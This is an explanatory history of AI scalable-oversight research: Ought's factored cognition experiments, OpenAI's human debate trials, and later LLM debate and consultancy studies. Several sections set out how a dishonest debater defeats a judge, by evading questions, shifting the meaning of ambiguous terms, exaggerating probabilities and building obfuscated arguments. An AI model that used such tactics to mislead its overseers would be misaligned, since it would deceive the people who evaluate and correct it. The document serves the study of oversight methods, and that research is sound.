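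In the longest chain, 41 people worked on one puzzle, and a mistake in one line of code remained to the end because it was hard to find in a ten-minute turn. One player recalled opening ten pages of notes and spending the whole turn reading them. The same player made the most progress when a predecessor had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Once someone had found a good way to divide the problem, a stranger could do a piece of it, but few people found a good way to divide it within their ten minutes.

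### From splitting the work to splitting the judging

In March 2019 Ought stopped asking people to produce answers in pieces and began asking them to judge answers in pieces. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) explains that experts who can already answer a question should do so, and that checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Ought had also found that any interesting task needed an enormous tree of subquestions. It considered having opponents choose which branches to examine, but that would have brought the experiment close to judging anyway.

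In the new design, a judge decided what a music review said about an album, but could read no more than 650 characters. Two experts had read the whole review. One gave an honest answer and the other a plausible false one, and neither could misquote the text. The judge could ask up to six questions. For each question, the experts again gave competing answers, and a different judge chose between them by the same procedure.

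These trees also grew too large. One ran for more than two months, with 42 subquestions and 22 participants, and never produced a verdict. Ought then let the two experts agree on a single branch to pursue and concede the rest. Debate uses the same shortcut. Irving and colleagues had reached it from complexity theory, while Ought adopted it because its experiments were not finishing. By October 2019, Ought had still not shown that the method worked reliably.

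Ought then ran a smaller experiment, reported in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), to test whether people could spot a false claim about a film review by checking each step of the argument for it separately. An expert read the review, wrote a claim that was clearly true or clearly false, and built an argument for it from subclaims and quotations. A second expert added quotations against it. Each judge then saw one step and rated how likely it was to hold. At least four people rated every step, and Ought rejected a claim if their combined rating for any step fell below a threshold.

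The main analysis covered 49 arguments and 2,722 ratings. With the settings that worked best for each version, the results were:

| | Claim alone | Claim and quotations | Claim, subclaims and quotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| Accuracy | 55% | 65% | 69% |

Ought chose those settings after seeing the data, which makes the method look more accurate. Accuracy in the longest version fell to 59 per cent with a different threshold and a different way of combining the ratings, and to 55 per cent with another pair of these settings. Judges disagreed widely about the same step. Ought's staff wrote both the claims and the arguments, and knew what the experiment was for.

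The most important comparison is between the last two columns. If factored cognition is right, people should be able to judge harder claims when the argument is divided into more, smaller steps. The difference between the columns was too small to show this, even though some judges of the longer arguments had more text to read. The experiment gives some evidence that people who see only one step can catch a bad argument, but almost none that dividing the argument further helps.

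One false claim was that a film was about a group of high-school activists, supported by quotations in which the characters were called "kids" and "brats". Anyone who read the whole review would realise that they were immature adults, one of them a college graduate, but the evidence was scattered across the review and a rebuttal could contain only 200 characters of quotation. In other cases the argument left something out, and the second expert could not point this out because no quotation showed the omission. Ought proposed to fix these problems by allowing rebuttals in the expert's own words and using larger trees.

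Ought did not run those experiments. It had finished its work on factored evaluation at the end of 2019 and turned to building Elicit, at first a tool for forecasters. Evans posted the film-review results on the forum LessWrong, where a commenter asked whether anyone knew what had happened and what it implied for alignment methods based on factored cognition.

Ought's *Judgmental forecasting today* (2020) partly explains the new direction. Human work was too expensive to provide good reasoning on a large scale, so Ought needed machine learning. Ought listed factored cognition among the "yet unproven" approaches that might take models beyond human performance, and saw forecasting as a place to try them. It later described Elicit, by then a research assistant, as an implementation of factored cognition. Ought had kept the idea but stopped the experiments designed to test whether it worked for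 people.

### Do hard problems split?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected to amplification in 2018 on the grounds that hard thinking cannot be divided into short, separate tasks. Someone who solves a deep problem has usually spent a long time building an understanding of it. Yudkowsky doubted that many people who each thought briefly about a fragment could together match the understanding of one person who had studied the whole problem.

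John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that ordinary working life had already settled the question. One of his examples was a business owner who needs a contract but doesn't know the law, while her lawyer doesn't know what she wants. Wentworth expected their contract to be worse than one written by an owner who is also an expert in contract law. People have faced this problem for centuries and could make a lot of money by solving it, yet they have found no general solution. He thought the relay experiment had failed just as anyone with experience of a company would have predicted. He also doubted that good intentions would help much, because the answers passed furthest up a very large tree may be the catchiest, even if everybody is honest.

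Factories and markets divide some kinds of work extremely well, but a general method for supervising AI has to divide nearly every important question, and then the subquestions too. A single part that nobody can split or answer directly may be enough to spoil the result.

Christiano replies that amplification requires much less of a team than an employer would. Christiano and colleagues argue that the division of labour need not be efficient. If ten copies of a model do only 10 per cent better together than one does alone, the model can learn from the difference and the next round can start from there. The copies can work one after another, and they have no careers or rival interests to protect. Human organisations lack these advantages and still often outperform individuals. The trained model learns to predict the team's answers, so it does not have to keep working in pieces and may find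 a way to treat the problem as a whole.

This last point limits what Ought's results can show about amplification. The fortieth person in a relay was no more capable than the first, whereas the assistants in amplification are supposed to improve with every round. But they improve only if H can combine their answers into a better answer than any one of them would have produced. If no way of splitting a question helps, X stops learning on that question, no matter how many rounds follow. Christiano and colleagues gave the example of comparing two designs for a transit system, which they divided into costs, usefulness and risks, but they left a convincing demonstration to future work.

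Wentworth recalls asking Christiano in 2019 what he would do when Ought's experiments failed. Christiano said he would go back to more foundational research, and by Wentworth's account he had largely done so by 2022.

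## The OpenAI human debate experiments, 2019 to 2020, and the obfuscated arguments problem

While Ought was testing whether people could divide up hard problems, researchers at OpenAI were preparing to test debate on people. Language models could not yet argue well in words, so in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell developed the 2018 proposal to have people play the debaters as well as the judge. Researchers in human-computer interaction already used a similar method, in which a hidden person plays the part of a machine that doesn't exist yet, but in the debate experiments everyone would know that the debaters were people. Because the experiments involved no machine learning, they belonged to social science, and Irving and Askell asked social scientists to help design them.

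The experiment would test whether the winning strategy is honest for a given judge and type of question. This is hard to test because honest debaters might beat a random group of opponents only because most people lie badly, whereas an AI system trained to win might lie very well. The researchers would have to find or train good liars. They would also need questions to which they knew the answer but the judge did not, with a wrong answer that sounded plausible. The full argument would have to be too long for one debater to write out, or it would be a poor test of debate. The debaters' voices and timing could not reveal who was lying. Some of these requirements conflict. For example, a physicist may understand a question perfectly but have no practice at misleading people about it.

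Irving and Askell had already tried a few debates informally. After a silent judge misunderstood the question in one debate, they held another in which the judge could interrupt. It was about how fast a quantum computer can solve Boolean satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any setting of a circuit's inputs makes its output true. Each debater could quote one sentence from Wikipedia, and everything else they said could be false. The dishonest debater described a fast method that does not work. The honest debater quoted the rule that the probabilities of all possible outcomes add up to one, then showed that a step in the method violated it. Everyone who judged the debate picked the honest debater, though Irving and Askell offered it only as an illustration.

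The researchers mainly feared that a method would succeed in an experiment but later fail with AI systems. They thought a negative result would be easier to believe, because if alignment gets harder as systems become more capable, a method that already fails with human debaters is unlikely to succeed with stronger ones.

### Physics questions and lay judges

In the second half of 2019, Barnes and colleagues settled on questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require a good understanding of physics but little calculation. One is about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The level stays the same. They had also tried reading questions in which the judge saw only quotations, much as Ought did, but they preferred physics because it made judges deal with unfamiliar concepts. They dropped a question about slinkies because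 videos showed what a slinky does but none of the debaters could explain why.

The debaters knew more physics than the judges. One argued honestly for the right answer, and the other defended a wrong answer. At first, they took turns writing whatever they liked, up to 350 characters at a time. Workers from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, were to read the transcripts and pick a winner. The researchers planned to compare the workers' accuracy after reading a debate with their accuracy before reading anything and after reading a single explanation that might be wrong.

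The researchers gave up this plan because the workers rushed. Even very smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on a debate did not reliably find the right answer. The researchers decided that measuring a small improvement over a baseline would be pointless while the method had such obvious faults. Their new, much higher target was for judges to be right more than 90 per cent of the time after at most ten minutes, and for everyone involved to feel that the liar was at a fundamental disadvantage.

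From then on they ran debates, mostly among themselves, and whenever the liar won they tried to identify the trick and change the rules to prevent it. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe the rules they had reached by December 2020. Outside judges had to pass a screening test, in which they had to answer all five questions about critical reasoning correctly and get at least one of several easy physics problems wrong. This showed that they were attentive but did not already know the physics.

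### Evasion and misleading framing

Debate works only if the honest debater can focus on a flaw until the judge sees it. In the free-text debates, the liar often prevented this. In one debate about an iceberg, the honest debater asked what would happen if the density of the ice varied. The liar pretended not to understand, asked what "varying" meant, and added a question about something else. The judge could not keep track of which questions still needed an answer. A judge who knows no physics cannot tell which of two alleged mistakes deserves attention, so careful reading would not have solved the problem.

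Barnes and colleagues replaced free text with rounds that narrowed the dispute:

1. One debater defends a claim and the other defends an objection to it.
2. At the same time, each writes an argument made of two to four smaller claims, in no more than 250 characters.
3. Each objects to any part of the other's argument, again within 250 characters.
4. Each concedes or contests the objections to their own argument.
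5. One contested objection becomes the subject of the next round.
6. When the debaters contest nothing further, or reach a limit on the number of rounds, the judge decides the last dispute. Whoever wins it wins the whole debate.

The researchers also had to decide who picks the objection in step 5. In 2019 they let the liar pick, as a precaution. If the choice alternated or was random, a liar could keep returning to the same question and the debate would never end. By 2020 a debater had to give up a small part of their score for the right to choose. An honest debater who knows where the flaw is gains more by winning than they give up. A liar who keeps searching a sound argument for a flaw loses points each time and never finds one.

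The liar could also break the problem down in a misleading way, using claims that could all be true but together pointed to the wrong answer. If the liar presented this framework well, the honest debater spent the whole debate attacking it and never explained the right framework. This is why both debaters write their own arguments simultaneously in step 2. The 2020 rules also added a question to every round: given everything the debaters have said here, which answer is better? The honest debater could make that question the subject of the next round when each of the liar's claims was true but the overall impression was false.

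A liar could also win by exaggerating probabilities. Suppose a claim has a 98 per cent chance of being true. The honest debater says 98 per cent and the liar says 99.99 per cent. If the judge rewards whoever gave the higher probability to the actual outcome, the liar wins 98 times in 100. Barnes and Christiano instead scored debaters by the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities they gave to that outcome. The liar then gains about 0.03 bits in each of the 98 cases but loses about 7.6 bits in each of the other two, and so loses on average.

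### Ambiguity and cross-examination

Narrowing the dispute made another problem, ambiguity, worse. A short claim out of context can mean several things, and the liar could choose the meaning that suited the current round. In another iceberg debate that Barnes and colleagues describe, the liar argued that once the air escapes, the iceberg floats lower and its displacement grows, which makes the water spill over. If "the iceberg" means the ice together with the air, its displacement does not increase. If it means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but that does not make the water spill over. The liar used one meaning when the honest debater attacked the first half of the argument and the other when the honest debater attacked the second half.

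The honest debater could try to explain this to the judge, but the explanation was hard to follow and used much of the character limit. The judge also could not simply penalise vague statements, because an honest debater restricted to 250 characters sometimes has to be vague too.

The solution was cross-examination. With AI debaters, the system would save a copy of a debater whenever it made a statement. Later, the opponent could put a question to that copy, which would not know what had happened in the debate since. For the iceberg, the question would be whether "displacement" refers to the ice and the air or only to the ice. The copy cannot tell which meaning will be convenient, so the liar has three options:

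- Always say that it means only the ice. The honest debater then attacks the step from greater displacement to spilled water.
- Always say that it means the ice and the air. The honest debater then attacks the claim that displacement increases.
- Give different answers to different copies. The honest debater asks several times and shows the judge the contradiction.

The idea came partly from complexity theory. Barnes said in a 2021 podcast interview with Daniel Filan that she had wanted debaters to write down in advance every claim they might need, but the list would have been far too long. Christiano mentioned the problem to Chelsea Voss, who had worked on a similar mechanism in complexity theory. Voss suggested questioning a version of the debater that lacked the later information.

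The new rule, cross-examination, was a theorist's suggestion that fixed a weakness the experiment had exposed. It also made the formal game more powerful. In the halving game from 2018, Alice states what a computer's memory contains halfway through a run, and Bob challenges one half. If the memory is too big for the judge to read, Alice can only summarise it, and one summary fits many possible memories. She can then defend the first half of the run using one possible memory and the second half using another. With cross-examination, Bob can ask earlier copies of Alice about any single bit, so she has to commit to one memory. Barnes and colleagues showed that this raises the power of debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have certificates that may be exponentially long.

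The researchers could not save a copy of a human debater, so they looked for substitutes. In one version, if an answer surprised the opponent, the debaters returned to the original statement, agreed on what it meant, and replayed the debate from there. This relied on good faith, because a debater who was losing could keep asking to go back. In another version, each debater had a teammate who saw the debate only up to the original statement and then answered the opponent's question, which gave debaters an incentive to leave clear notes about what they meant.

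### A flaw that neither debater can find

The researchers could not prevent one trick. Barnes met an early example when she played both sides of a debate about whether water squirts further from one of two pipes. She was confident that, without friction, it squirts equally far from both, because otherwise somebody could build a perpetual motion machine. As the liar, she appealed to Bernoulli's principle, which relates the speed of a fluid to its pressure. The principle seemed to imply that the pressure was higher in one pipe, so its water would go further. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this was wrong but couldn't say where the mistake was.

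A judge might have preferred the argument about perpetual motion because it is simpler, but she would have had to weigh two long arguments against each other. Debate is supposed to spare her this, especially in fields she doesn't understand, by leaving her only one small dispute to settle, and the honest debater could not find the right one.

Barnes and Christiano call arguments like the liar's obfuscated. They illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes that are extremely hard to find. Suppose the liar claims that RSA-2048 is itself prime. Barnes and Christiano have the liar split the possible factors into two ranges, but the odds are easier to see with 1,000 ranges.

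If a number is not prime, it has a prime factor no larger than its square root. The liar therefore divides the candidates up to the square root into 1,000 blocks and claims, for each block, that it contains no factor. She chooses the boundaries so that, as far as anyone can tell, the factor is equally likely to be in any block. Together these subclaims imply that the number is prime. One is false and the other 999 are true, but neither debater knows which one is false, since knowing that would already be progress towards finding the factor.

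The honest debater can only pick one of the 1,000 blocks at random. Even if the judge can check a whole block once the debate reaches it, the honest debater exposes the lie in only one of 1,000 debates on average, and the liar wins the rest. Training on these verdicts would teach the model to lie. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding the false subclaim, the judge would have to check 950 blocks, so the debate would save almost no work. Barnes and Christiano point out that if there were enough computing power to check that many steps, the debaters might as well write out their whole arguments and have a model of the judge look for errors.

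The honest debater knows that one of the subclaims must be false and can say so. But if the judge accepts this as a refutation, a dishonest debater can defeat any sound argument by saying the same thing about it. Suppose the honest debater uses a primality test to show that RSA-2048 is not prime without finding its factors. One simple test uses the fact that, if an odd number n is prime, dividing 2ⁿ⁻¹ by n leaves a remainder of 1. For 15, the calculation is 2¹⁴ = 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 15. This shows that 15 is not prime without identifying its factors, 3 and 5.

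For RSA-2048, the same calculation takes about 2,000 squarings. An opponent could claim to know that one of them is wrong without knowing which, but this excuse is much weaker than it was for the 1,000 blocks, because either debater can repeat the calculation and name the first step that comes out differently. The proof that the test works is also short enough for a debater to find a mistake in it. A single error would ruin either long argument, but the debaters could locate it only in the primality test.

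A judge could learn this difference and reject arguments that involve searching for factors, so Barnes and Christiano did not think the example itself would defeat debate. They were worried because a liar can build a similar argument on almost any subject.

### How to build an obfuscated argument

Suppose the liar has to defend a false conclusion F. She picks a statement A that neither debater can settle and that is about as likely to be true as false, and claims both that A is true and that A implies F. If A is false, her first claim is wrong, and if A is true, her second claim is wrong because F is false. So exactly one claim is wrong, and nobody in the debate knows which. She can split each claim again with a slightly more complicated version of the same method, which still leaves exactly one false claim. After ten splits there are 1,024 claims, and a random challenge has less than a one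 in a thousand chance of finding the false one.

The dishonest debater looks for a statement that an honest debater might plausibly make, that would support her answer, and that is about 50 per cent likely to be true even if her answer is wrong. She repeats this many times. If this works, she ends up either defending something true or having several useful falsehoods that her opponent has not challenged.

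Barnes and Christiano believed they could do this for every physics question they had studied. They published examples about icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. In each case, it was unclear at the early splits which half contained the mistake, and they knew no easier way to find it than checking every step.

Honest arguments looked too similar for the judge to tell them apart. The researchers wrote out two honest arguments in the same form, and one reached about 30 steps before it was half finished. The judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident to side with the honest debater on a single step, a requirement that Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable. Even at 99 per cent confidence per step, an argument that needs all 30 steps has only about a 74 per cent chance of being right if errors are independent.

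The similarity arises because experts often know things for reasons they can't easily explain to a layperson. A physicist may have learned from solving many problems that arguments about energy tend to be simpler than arguments about forces. She may therefore suspect the liar's approach, but she can't justify her suspicion to the judge step by step. Barnes and Christiano thought that experts can justifiably be 90 per cent confident of far more answers than they could defend to that standard in a reasonable time, with each step clear to a layperson.

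An obvious response is to debate whether the liar's argument is obfuscated. Barnes agreed that this was the natural next step, but she expected the same difficulty, since the reasons for suspicion would again come from experience, which a lay judge lacks on every question. She told Filan that she might notice something odd in an argument about mechanics but would have no idea what a normal argument looks like in quantum physics.

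### What the theorem had left out

The 2018 theorem did not predict this failure because Irving and colleagues assumed that the debaters had unlimited computing power. With that power, Bob could find the flaw in an argument of any length. Here, he would factor RSA-2048 and point to the block with the factor in it.

Their own example of counting primes stops working when the debaters' abilities are limited. Suppose the debaters can count primes exactly in any range of up to 1,024 numbers, but can only estimate the count for longer ranges. A range of about a million numbers contains 1,024 of these short ranges. Alice overstates the total by eight, and each time a range is halved, she divides the excess between the halves. If her estimates are otherwise accurate, at most eight of the short ranges can contain an error. Bob has to guess which half to challenge until they reach a range he can count,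 so his chance of reaching an error is below 1 per cent.

According to Barnes and Christiano, this means that if the debaters can only perform polynomial-time computations, debate can establish only conclusions in MA. For problems in this class, someone can write out a complete proof that a judge with access to random numbers can check in polynomial time. Researchers had hoped that a short debate could replace an argument far too long to write down. With limited debaters, the argument must be short enough for them to write down, though it can still be much too long for a person to read.

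In a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Irving said the problem "was found first in empirics". He recalled that Barnes ran debates, finding and fixing flaws in quick succession, until the researchers got stuck on this one. He added that it is easy to write down a theoretical model of the problem, but that nobody yet has a good solution.

Barnes and Christiano say that Irving and others had raised the general problem years earlier in theoretical work, when they noted that the best move in a debate might be too hard to compute. But nobody had shown that a liar could create this situation at will, in ordinary language, and make it look like honest argument. People discovered this in the experiments, while trying hard to win debates about icebergs. A formal version followed quickly. The write-up of the 2019 work includes a debate about whether a certain string of bits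 exists, in which the honest debater knows that it does but cannot find it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* treats the fact that the problem "emerged naturally" in these experiments as a sign that AI debaters are likely to be drawn to obfuscation too.

Amplification has the same weakness, even though nobody in it is trying to win. Suppose H, the person in charge, wants to know whether RSA-2048 is prime. She asks copies of the model X whether each of the 1,000 blocks contains a factor. X cannot find the factor, so every copy reports that its block has none. Only one of them is wrong, but H combines their answers and concludes that the number is prime. Barnes told a reader that amplification's equivalent of an obfuscated argument is a set of subquestions that includes some the model can't answer. Without going through the whole tree, H cannot always tell such a set from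 one that leads to the right answer. Irving told 80,000 Hours that any method of scalable oversight could run into this problem once the systems are too capable for people to supervise reliably, though he did not consider it certain.

### How much the experiments established

The evidence that obfuscated arguments defeat debate is suggestive but informal. Barnes told Filan that "experiments" was "a slightly strong word" for what she had done. The researchers wrote a number of these arguments, looked them over, and concluded that a practised debater could probably produce them in general. Barnes did not claim to have shown this robustly or in a way that ought to convince others. The researchers also had not systematically tested whether other physicists could find the flaws, and an honest debater who knew the subject better might have found them.

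The team's methods also limit what their results can show. The researchers gave up on statistical comparisons and relied on their own judgement about which rules had worked. The same people often wrote the rules, played the debaters and decided why a debate had gone wrong. This was a quick way to find faults, but it gives little evidence of how often each fault would occur. In free-text debates, evasion and ambiguity were already so effective that it was less clear how much the liar gained from obfuscation. Most of the questions were physics puzzles, which may be unusual in allowing so many plausible ways to break a problem down.

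Barnes later suggested that the honest debaters may have chosen poor tactics. They could perhaps have built sturdier arguments from several independent lines of evidence, so that one doubtful step would not have ruined the case. If three independent arguments each have an 80 per cent chance of being sound, and any one of them is enough, the chance that all three fail is less than 1 per cent. Better debaters might therefore have won some of the debates that the honest side lost. Greater skill could also help dishonest debaters, since Barnes suspected that obfuscation does not come naturally to people and that AI systems might be better at it.

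Barnes and Christiano did not think more debates between people were the best way forward. They wanted either to find a restricted class of arguments in which debaters can reliably locate flaws, or to find another way to check what a model has learned from experience. Christiano worked on an idea for the second approach, which Barnes called imitative generalisation. In her example, a model has to label photographs of dogs, and every husky in its training data stands in snow. An ordinary model might learn to label any snowy picture as a husky. Imitative generalisation would instead search for a written guide to dog breeds that people find plausible in advance and that helps them label the training pictures correctly. People would reject a guide that identified huskies by the snow. Barnes admitted that nobody had a practical version. The first approach, restricting the arguments, led to new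 debate protocols from theorists in 2023 and 2025.

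## Experiments with language models and human judges, 2022 onwards

By 2022 language models could hold a conversation, summarise a book and criticise their own summaries, so the companies that built them began testing oversight methods on them instead of on human stand-ins. Most researchers who took up debate then had a more modest goal than Barnes and Christiano had. They measured whether judges who read opposing arguments pick the right answer more often than judges who do not.

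### The companies' case for experiments

OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) describes an "iterative, empirical approach" under which the company would try to align its most capable systems and learn where each technique failed. OpenAI planned to train models first on human feedback, then to help people evaluate other models, and finally to do alignment research. It knew of no method that would keep working however capable systems became, and thought one would be very hard to find. It hoped instead to build a system that could do alignment research faster than people, who would review the results. It did not think this required any fundamentally new ideas.

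OpenAI already had some results in scalable oversight, which means helping people to evaluate models. It was working mainly on recursive reward modelling, which Leike and colleagues had proposed at DeepMind. One model summarised the chapters of a book so that people could judge a summary of the whole book. Another wrote critical comments on summaries, and people who read the comments found 50 per cent more flaws on average. The comments also helped readers find flaws in summaries that people had deliberately made plausible but wrong.

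In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to carry out the plan in *Introducing Superalignment*. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, and aimed to solve the main technical problems of aligning superhuman systems within four years. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024.

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues more fully for working this way. Anthropic believes that researchers rarely make rapid progress without close contact with what they study, and that there are too many possible systems, failures and remedies to explore "from the armchair alone". A researcher who relies on theory might work for years on a problem that never arises and overlook one that does. Anthropic still sees a place for theory, and expects good experiments to improve it. It also has a practical reason for building large models itself, since methods such as debate work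 only on large models.

This case depends on today's models being a good guide to later ones. OpenAI listed this dependence among the weaknesses of its plan, since a sudden jump in ability could make most of what it had learned from current models useless. Its later *How we think about safety and alignment* still describes such lessons as useful but not definitive. The discovery of obfuscated arguments supports Anthropic on one point, since it came from experiments. But the people in those experiments argued far better than any model of the time, so a researcher who had tested only models in 2019 would have missed the problem.

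### Sandwiching

To study oversight before models overtake everyone, an experimenter needs a task on which a model is better than some people and worse than others. Ajeya Cotra proposed such experiments in 2021 and called the design sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between those of two groups of people. With the supply contract, it would work like this:

1. Lay readers try to find the faults in the contract with the help of a model that knows more law than they do. They may use any technique, but they may not consult a lawyer.
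2. Lawyers, who know more than the model, grade the result.
3. If the lay readers have done worse than lawyers would have, the researchers change the technique and try again.

The lawyers have to wait until the end to take part because scalable oversight is meant for tasks where there will be no experts to consult.

Bowman and colleagues tried the design in 2022 on two multiple-choice tests: MMLU, which covers subjects from school mathematics to professional law, and QuALITY, which covers reading comprehension of long passages. Participants could discuss each question with a chatbot that often made mistakes, and on QuALITY they had too little time to read the passage properly. On both tests they did substantially better than the chatbot alone and better than people without it, so they must have caught some of its errors.

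However, the chatbot had no incentive to mislead the participants. A model trained to win people's approval does have that incentive, as Wen and colleagues later found, so the participants' success shows little about how well they would have done with such a model. Debate is meant to help people when a model has an incentive to mislead them, and researchers began testing it on the same reading questions.

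### Debates about a hidden passage

QuALITY suits debate experiments because the experimenter can easily put the judge at a disadvantage by showing the passage only to the debaters. English teachers wrote many of the questions to require an understanding of the whole passage, and most people who had only 45 seconds to skim it got them wrong. For debates, researchers usually keep the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, so a judge who guesses is right half the time.

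The earliest results were disappointing. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish and colleagues asked people who knew a passage to write an argument for each answer. Judges who had not read the whole passage were no more accurate with the arguments than without them. Extracts the writers selected from the passage did help. In a follow-up, Parrish and colleagues let each side reply to the other and still found no significant improvement.

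*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) reported a clearly positive result with more practised debaters. Julian Michael said in a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, that his group had hired half of New York University's debate team. The paper also introduced consultancy, the baseline that most later researchers have used. In consultancy, a single adviser argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge questions the adviser before deciding. This resembles RLHF with a persuasive model, since the judge hears the best case for whatever the model claims and nobody argues the other side.

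Judges were right 84 per cent of the time after debates and 74 per cent of the time after consultancies. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) explains that many of the mistakes in consultancies happened because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. An opponent who has read the passage can quote what the adviser leaves out. Judges' confidence was also a better guide to their accuracy after debates. But when GPT-4 played the debaters, debate lost its advantage, so part of the benefit came from the students' skill.

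The *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* by Ansh Radhakrishnan describes an attempt to do without human debaters and judges. In the OpenAI experiments, Barnes and Christiano had kept adding rules to narrow the dispute, but Anthropic and its partners at New York University planned to impose no structure and have the judge consider the whole argument. They hoped debaters and judges would learn good habits through training. The judge could leave the debate undecided if neither side made a convincing case, which was meant to reduce the harm from obfuscated arguments.

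In the tested version, two copies of Claude 2 each wrote one argument without seeing the other's. A program checked every quotation against the passage and marked it as verified or unverified, and the judge was told to trust only the verified ones. In a talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Sam Bowman said that because of this kind of evidence, training debaters to win should not immediately teach them to make things up.

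A debater's reward was the judge's log-odds for its answer, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability the judge gave that answer to the probability it gave the other. If the judge gave answer A a probability of 75 per cent, the debater for A received ln(0.75/0.25), or about 1.1, and its opponent lost the same amount. At 95 per cent, the reward was about 2.9. The researchers also trained the judge on the right answers to 1,586 questions and tested it on 500 others.

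| Training steps | Judge who read the arguments | Judge who saw only the question and answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% |

Training therefore increased the benefit of reading the arguments from about 6 to 11 percentage points. The judge could already answer two thirds of the questions correctly without reading the passage or any argument (second column), presumably because some wrong answers sound wrong, so accuracy needs to be compared with this baseline.

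Other results were less encouraging. When both debaters improved together, the judge did not become noticeably more accurate, though the case for debate assumes that strong opponents expose each other's mistakes. When one debater was stronger than the other, the judge became much less accurate if the stronger one was lying. Radhakrishnan claimed only that the method showed promise in a simple setting and that models like Claude 2 were capable enough for research on it.

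Khan and colleagues found larger gains in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), again using hidden passages and verified quotations. Human judges reached 88 per cent accuracy after debates between models, compared with 60 per cent without any help. Weaker models acting as judges reached 76 per cent, compared with 48 per cent without help. They also made the debaters more persuasive by generating several arguments at each turn and keeping the one a judge model rated most convincing. The judges' accuracy rose, as predicted in the 2018 proposal.

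In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael looked for the same effect after training a model on debates against itself, with a model as judge. The judge became more accurate as the debaters got better at winning. When they trained a single adviser to be persuasive, the judge did not become more accurate. The comparison is more informative than either result alone because both setups trained models to persuade, but only the debaters had an opponent.

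### Why the results differ

In every successful experiment so far, the debaters had read something that the judge had not. The lay reader of the supply contract, by contrast, has every page in front of her and still misses the flaw. When Khan and colleagues let the judge see the passage, debate lost much of its advantage. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) concludes that some of the gains come from finding evidence for the judge rather than helping her check an argument.

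Verified quotations make the hidden-passage game even easier for the honest side. Like the pixels in the 2018 digit experiment, they are evidence that a debater can select but not falsify. Disputes about law or physics may have no equivalent, because the judge can confirm that a textbook contains a sentence but not that the sentence applies.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), by Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind, tested debate on reading questions and on problems in mathematics, coding, logic and image interpretation. On most of these tasks the judge saw everything the debaters saw but was a weaker model. Debate beat consultancy on every type of task when the experimenters randomly assigned the answer the adviser argued for. Compared with having the judge answer alone, debate was clearly better only on reading questions where the debaters saw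 a passage that the judge could not, and results on the other tasks were mixed.

Whether debate seems to work can depend on the baseline. Suppose a judge answers 75 per cent of questions correctly alone. In consultancy, where a single adviser argues for one answer, she is right 95 per cent of the time when the adviser is right, but only 45 per cent of the time when the adviser is wrong. If the adviser defends the wrong answer half the time, her accuracy in consultancy is 70 per cent. A debate that leaves her at 75 per cent would then beat consultancy by five points without improving on her accuracy alone.

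Suppose instead that the adviser chooses its own answer and is right nine times in ten. The same judge is now right 90 per cent of the time, which makes the debate look worse than consultancy. But she still accepts more than half of the adviser's wrong answers, and a model in training would be rewarded for those. Because overall accuracy doesn't show this, the DeepMind team ran a version in which the adviser or one of the debaters chose which side to argue. They found that the judge accepted wrong choices less often in debate than in consultancy.

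*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) proposes to measure the advantage of honesty more directly, as the difference between the score a protocol gives a model for telling the truth and the score it gives for deception. It argues that experiments designed around debate tell researchers little about how other protocols would perform, whereas they can calculate this difference for any protocol.

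Most of these researchers prompted existing models to debate instead of training them to. Debate is studied mainly as a training method, and the DeepMind team acknowledged that it had no direct evidence on that use, but thought it sensible to check first whether debates helped a judge at all. An untrained debater may argue the honest side weakly, which would lower the judge's accuracy, but it may also lie poorly, which would raise it. The experiments therefore cannot show whether training would make judges more or less accurate.

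### Could these experiments have detected obfuscated arguments?

Irving and Barnes both argued in 2025 that the later experiments had revealed little about the problem that stopped the OpenAI team. In a public discussion of a new debate protocol, Irving said that experiments since 2020 had been too weak, in various ways, to detect obfuscated arguments, so nobody had done enough empirical work on the details. Barnes wanted experimenters to use well-informed, well-trained human judges who engage deeply with each debate, and to test whether those judges reach the right answer very reliably. She objected to the usual aim of beating a baseline by a statistically significant margin because it requires many debates, so each has to be cheap and shallow.

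A rough calculation supports her view. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 75 to 80 per cent at the usual level of significance, an experimenter needs about 1,100 separate judgements with debate and another 1,100 without. At an hour each, which is how long OpenAI's most careful judges spent, these would take 2,200 hours. Reading-comprehension questions with short arguments take much less time to judge, but obfuscated arguments are unlikely to occur there, since both debaters can search the passage for the flaw.

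Even if a few liars won by obfuscation, their wins would be hard to tell from ordinary mistakes by the judge. Human judges in the experiment by Khan and colleagues were wrong 12 per cent of the time. An accuracy of 88 per cent is good enough for measuring whether debate helps, and close to the 90 per cent that Barnes and her colleagues had demanded in 2019. In training, however, it matters a great deal why the liars won. Debaters can learn nothing from wins that came by chance, but if one trick explains most of the wins, the debaters will learn to use it whenever they can.

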